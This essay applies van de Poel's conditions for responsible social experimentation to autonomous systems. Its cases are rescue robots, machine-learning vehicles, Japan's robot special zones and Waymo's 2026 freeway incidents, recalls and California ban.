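The choice of measure can change where a rescue drone should search. Suppose there are 30 victims near the base, of whom 10 per cent will die without early help, and 10 victims in an outer district, of whom 60 per cent will. If the drone can search only one area in time, searching near the base would find three times as many people, but searching the outer district would reach six people who would otherwise die, rather than three. The area near the base is the better choice under Schiaffonati's measure for the gas-leak trial, the number of victims located in a given time. An engineer who adopted that measure for purely technical reasons would still be taking a position on condition 15.

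Condition 16 requires that harm be reversible or, where this is impossible, that someone compensate for it. Schiaffonati suggests compensating with money, much as insurance does now. Payment may be the best available remedy for a crushed hand, but someone killed by a robot cannot receive it, so protection against the gravest harms has to come mostly from the earlier conditions.

### Obligations that can give way

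A rescue in a real disaster would thus fail several of the conditions, at least as they stand. Van de Poel's general reply to such difficulties is that the conditions are *prima facie* obligations, which hold unless a stronger moral reason overrides them. He also considers them open to revision if applying them often leads to morally undesirable results, and he offers them as a framework for argument rather than a checklist. He thinks a list meant to settle every case without further discussion would repeat the overconfidence of the predictive methods he wants to avoid.

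The idea of overriding works well when rescuers could respect a condition but have a better reason not to, for instance if they skip a slow privacy procedure to reach someone sooner. But rescuers cannot inform an unconscious victim at all, so they are not overriding a duty to inform her. Schiaffonati's wording suits this case better, since she calls the conditions provisional in the sense that people cannot apply them under some circumstances. However, if a condition does not apply, experimenters may conclude that they owe the victim nothing under it. It seems better to look for a substitute, such as approval by the city beforehand and an explanation to the victim once she has recovered.

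Such substitutes would revise the list for rescue work, which van de Poel invites. Revision was planned from the beginning. 4TU, a federation of Dutch technical universities, describes a research programme that would apply conditions for responsible experimentation to nanotechnology, biotechnology and nuclear technology, then refine them. These fields rarely involve trapped, unconscious subjects, so rescue robotics could teach the framework's users something new.

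This flexibility means that the list often does not settle what to do. A robot that has moved dummies safely but never a person might reach an unconscious woman in a building that may collapse, with human rescuers forty minutes away. Condition 8 favours moving her, since she could well benefit, but condition 5 counts against it, because the robot has not yet worked up to carrying people. Van de Poel does not rank the conditions or give a threshold at which one overrides another, and he leaves how to organise the necessary debates to another article. Schiaffonati calls his framework a promising starting point in *Explorative Experiments and Digital Humanism*, but she does not rank the conditions there either.

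A fire brigade could hold that debate before an emergency, because it cannot do so while a building is collapsing. It could write down which conditions may be set aside in which circumstances, who decides, and what the brigade owes the victim afterwards. The sixteen conditions would be a good agenda, but the brigade would have to write the rules itself.

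## What the proposal implies for releasing autonomous systems to the public

When a company sells household robots or runs driverless taxis, the people around the machines may not know that a trial is under way, whereas a fire brigade that sends a robot into a damaged building knows it is trying something new. In 2018, Amigoni and Schiaffonati left consumer robots to future work. Later work has come closer to the subject but has not addressed it directly.

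### Systems that surprise their designers

Schiaffonati's 2022 article extends the argument to machine learning. In the older kind of AI, a designer represents a problem explicitly, for example by writing down the pieces and legal moves of chess. The program uses this representation to choose a move, and if it plays badly, the designer can adjust the part that evaluates positions. With machine learning, the designer chooses only a family of models, such as neural networks, and an algorithm fills in the details from data. She no longer fully understands why the system reaches one solution rather than another, and when it fails, she mostly has to try a different family of models.

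Schiaffonati calls the result severe uncertainty, meaning gaps in knowledge that are hard to express even as probabilities. One of her examples is software that lets an autonomous vehicle recognise where it is. Researchers found that some networks trained to categorise scenes did this better than networks trained to recognise objects, and she says nobody could have predicted that without experiments. Her claim seems too strong, since a street corner is more like a scene than an object and someone might have guessed right. Her argument still holds, though, because a plausible guess is not enough reason to put a car on the road.

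The ethical part of the article changes less. Schiaffonati mentions driverless vehicles and household assistants as systems whose unpredictability could have dramatic effects, but she again applies the sixteen conditions to rescue robots. Machine learning seems to make it harder to contain risks (condition 4) and scale up safely (condition 5). A company can copy the same learned software into thousands of cars, so a gap in what the software has learned will be in all of them. Each new car can then repeat the same mistake, whereas new human drivers would mostly make different ones.

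Few researchers have taken up the original proposal. By June 2026, the 2018 article by Amigoni and Schiaffonati had 17 citations in the academic database Scopus and 13 in another, Web of Science. Citations measure academic attention, though, and a regulator could take a similar approach without having read the article.

### Is "experiment" the right word?

The philosopher Martin Peterson criticized the underlying view in *New Technologies Should Not Be Treated as Social Experiments* (2013), and van de Poel replied in the same journal, *Ethics, Policy and Environment*, with *Why New Technologies Should be Conceived as Social Experiments* (2013). According to van de Poel, Peterson objects that the view replaces the question "Is technology X ethically acceptable?" with a different one. *Technology Assessments and Social Experiments*, Oxford University Press' summary of a chapter in Peterson's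 engineering textbook, gives the new question as "Is technology X an ethically acceptable social experiment?" and acknowledges that it might be easier to answer.

Whether the objection succeeds depends on why people disagree about a technology. Suppose a company builds a robot that patrols a warehouse and reports which workers talk about joining a union. The company could start with one warehouse, keep careful records and be ready to stop at any time. Most critics would object to the robot's purpose, and introducing it carefully would not answer them. Van de Poel's list can take their complaint into account, because condition 8 requires that people can reasonably expect social benefits and condition 12 gives the workers some influence. But applying condition 8 requires judging the robot's purpose, which brings back much of the old question.

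The new question is more useful when people disagree because they do not yet know the effects. Before driverless cars had met many roadworks, nobody could say how safely they would handle them, but people could still ask who would keep the records and who could take the cars off the road. They can also ask these questions again for each new city or type of road, whereas a single verdict on "driverless cars" would be too coarse to be useful. Asking about the experiment helps people manage uncertainty about a technology, but Peterson's objection still applies because they also have to decide whether the technology's purpose is acceptable.

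Peterson (2017), in *What is the Point of Thinking of New Technologies as Social Experiments?*, criticised three possible motivations for this view. Its defenders point out that experimenters monitor what happens and can stop the experiment. But a regulator could require both for a product that nobody calls an experiment, which suggests that these duties matter more than whether the release is called an experiment.

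Kroes, in *Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems*, denies that introducing a technology is an experiment in the sense natural and social scientists use. He thinks the difference is clearest when a system needs more than its technology to work. A driverless taxi, for example, also depends on traffic law, the police and road contractors. Schiaffonati cites Kroes and accepts that, in such cases, the experimenter no longer directs events from outside. Kroes's argument therefore does little to weaken the idea of an explorative experiment, which doesn't assume full control. But it is a reason against presenting a product launch as if it had the authority of controlled science.

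A company might use the prestige of the word "experiment" to excuse a risk it imposed on people who never agreed to it, describing their injuries as a necessary part of learning. Van de Poel uses the word for the opposite purpose, to hold developers to the standards of research. In medicine, review boards can enforce those standards by refusing permission for an experiment. Unless some outside body can enforce them for autonomous systems, calling a release an experiment would mostly benefit the company.

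Schiaffonati rejects the precautionary principle as an alternative because she thinks it could stop any technology whose effects are uncertain. But many options lie between a ban and a full release, such as keeping a trained driver in a self-driving car or limiting a trial to one district.

### Japan's special zones

According to Oxford University Press's summary of Peterson's chapter, nobody has formally tested the idea of treating technologies as ongoing experiments, "at least not in an institutionalized form". Japan has come fairly close. Under a 2002 law, local governments can ask for exemptions from national regulations within a defined area, and the national government can extend an exemption nationwide if it works well. The first such zone for robots opened in Fukuoka and Kitakyushu in 2003. Researchers from Waseda University tested two-legged robots on public roads there between 2004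 and 2007, as Weng, Sugahara and colleagues describe in *Intersection of "Tokku" Special Zone, Robots, and the Law* (2015). Other zones followed, including one in Tsukuba.

Researchers can reproduce a kerb or a wet pavement in a laboratory, but they cannot easily reproduce encounters with passers-by who did not volunteer, or with a police officer who has to decide whether a walking robot is a vehicle or a pedestrian. Trials in the zones test the law as well as the robot, because officials can find out which rules get in the way of a safe robot and which rules are missing. If something goes wrong, both the robots and the legal exemption are confined to a known area.

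The zones fit condition 5 well because they start small, and condition 11 because they need a government's approval. They serve residents less well, because residents cannot individually refuse to take part. A few robots on a few streets also cannot show how thousands would affect a city, so even a successful zone leaves much to learn after a wider release.

### Waymo on city streets and freeways

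Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, is a much larger case. Amigoni, Schiaffonati and van de Poel did not apply the conditions to it in the works discussed above, so the judgements that follow are not theirs.

Waymo compared the 271.3 million miles that its cars had driven without a human driver up to June 2026 with police records of human driving in the same areas. Its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers:

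*reduction = 1 − 0.67 / 3.77 ≈ 82 per cent*

Over the whole distance, this comes to 841 fewer injury crashes. The human rate is adjusted for the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that people do not report to the police. With reported crashes alone, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction would still be about 74 per cent. In an independent study of roughly 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

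But Waymo left freeways out of its human benchmark, and the trouble in 2026 was on freeways. In a recall report to NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, Waymo described six events in Phoenix in April in which its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks. Its safety committee restricted freeway driving while engineers made changes. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo paused its freeway rides and in June recalled the software, which affected up to 3,871 vehicles according to NHTSA. It was the company's sixth recall, by the count in Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*

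Freeway rides resumed later in the year, and the problem came back. Three cars entered closed lanes on Route 101 on 5 November (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere it offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

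After 271 million miles, Waymo's cars are hard to call experimental with respect to injuries on the streets of Phoenix or San Francisco. They are still experimental with respect to freeway roadworks, and may also be in heavy snow, since the cities in Waymo's data get little of it.

### Watching, stopping and scaling up

Waymo meets much of condition 2, on monitoring. It has to report even minor crashes to the federal regulator, and it publishes the data behind its comparison so that others can check it. But crash counts miss some dangers. The three cars on Route 101 did not hit anyone, so in a table of crashes per mile they would appear, if at all, only as miles driven without a crash. The company's committee and the DMV had to look at near misses separately. In the Interstate 280 case, a video by another driver had spread widely before the DMV's order became public.

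Under Condition 3, the people in charge must be able and willing to adapt or stop the experiment. Both Waymo and the state have stopped freeway rides. California had already shown that it would act when Waymo's former competitor Cruise lost its permits to deploy cars and to test them without a human operator, according to the California State Assembly. New state rules also let local emergency officials order driverless cars to leave an area and stay out of it, Sierra Daily News reports. This power is somewhat like the red button that Schiaffonati wanted for rescue robots, but it applies to a whole fleet.

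Waymo has done less well at adapting. It made changes after the events in Phoenix and recalled its software after those in the Bay Area, but its cars were still entering closed lanes in November. The DMV now wants proof that the cars can reliably detect roadworks and emergency vehicles before it lets them back on the freeways.

Waymo also scales up in stages, as condition 5 requires. It generally begins in a city with a specialist behind the wheel, then carries employees without one, and later admits the public. In Houston, Waymo carried more than 100,000 people from a waiting list between February and August 2026 before opening the service to everyone. California also regulates in stages, with separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and deployment. A 2025 draft of the California DMV's rules included a requirement for 50,000 miles of driverless testing in the intended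 operating conditions.

Such a test can establish little about injuries. At the human rate of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, a car would average 0.19 of them in 50,000 miles, and its chance of having none would be about *e*^(−0.19), or 83 per cent. A car no safer than a human driver would therefore probably finish the test without an injury crash, and so would many less safe cars. The test can reveal frequent faults, but finding rarer ones requires far more driving. This supports van de Poel's claim that large uncertainties remain until a technology is in use.

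The cars did not necessarily have to do all that driving without anyone at the wheel. After the November ban, Waymo kept testing on freeways with trained specialists in the driver's seat. This seems to have been another reasonable way to learn about roadworks, so condition 1 counts against the driverless freeway rides. Supervised tests might have missed some of the failures, but after the June recall Waymo had a strong reason to rely on such tests for longer.

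### People who did not order a taxi

Public bodies approved the service, which partly meets condition 11. The California Public Utilities Commission (2026) approved Waymo's updated passenger safety plan on 14 August, for a larger service area and a new vehicle, more than six months after the company applied. The commission's staff gave the approval, so its democratic legitimacy is indirect. The approval also applies only in California. The state's DMV could not close a freeway in Phoenix to the cars, and riders and drivers there depended on Waymo's decision to pause.

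People can easily withdraw (condition 13) before they book a ride, but withdrawing is harder once the ride has begun. SFist (2026) quotes a passenger who said in May that he "felt utterly helpless" as his taxi drove through cones and past construction trucks at speed. Other road users have no comparable choice. Drivers can avoid Waymo's cars only by avoiding the roads those cars use, and road workers cannot do their jobs elsewhere.

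One reply is that people outside the taxis do not need to withdraw if the taxis make them safer. This reply is fairly good for city streets, because Waymo found 93 per cent fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than with human drivers. Consent matters less to someone whose risk has gone down, although she might still want a say in what happens on her street. The reply does not work for the closed freeway lanes, where passengers got a faster journey while road crews and police officers faced the danger. This is also a problem under condition 15, on the fair distribution of hazards and benefits.

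These people have only a little of the influence that condition 12 would give them. Anyone can comment when the state writes its rules, and the California DMV changed a provision on emergency zones after stakeholders complained that the draft went beyond what state law required. But this change seems to have reduced what companies must do. People can also post a video, though an official may never see it.

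The DMV could give road workers more influence while it decides whether to reopen the freeways. It could ask highway crews and patrol officers to design closures to test Waymo's cars, with a specialist at the wheel, and to say which mistakes should count as failures. They know how cones get knocked over and how a closure changes during a night's work, and they would bear the risk being tested.
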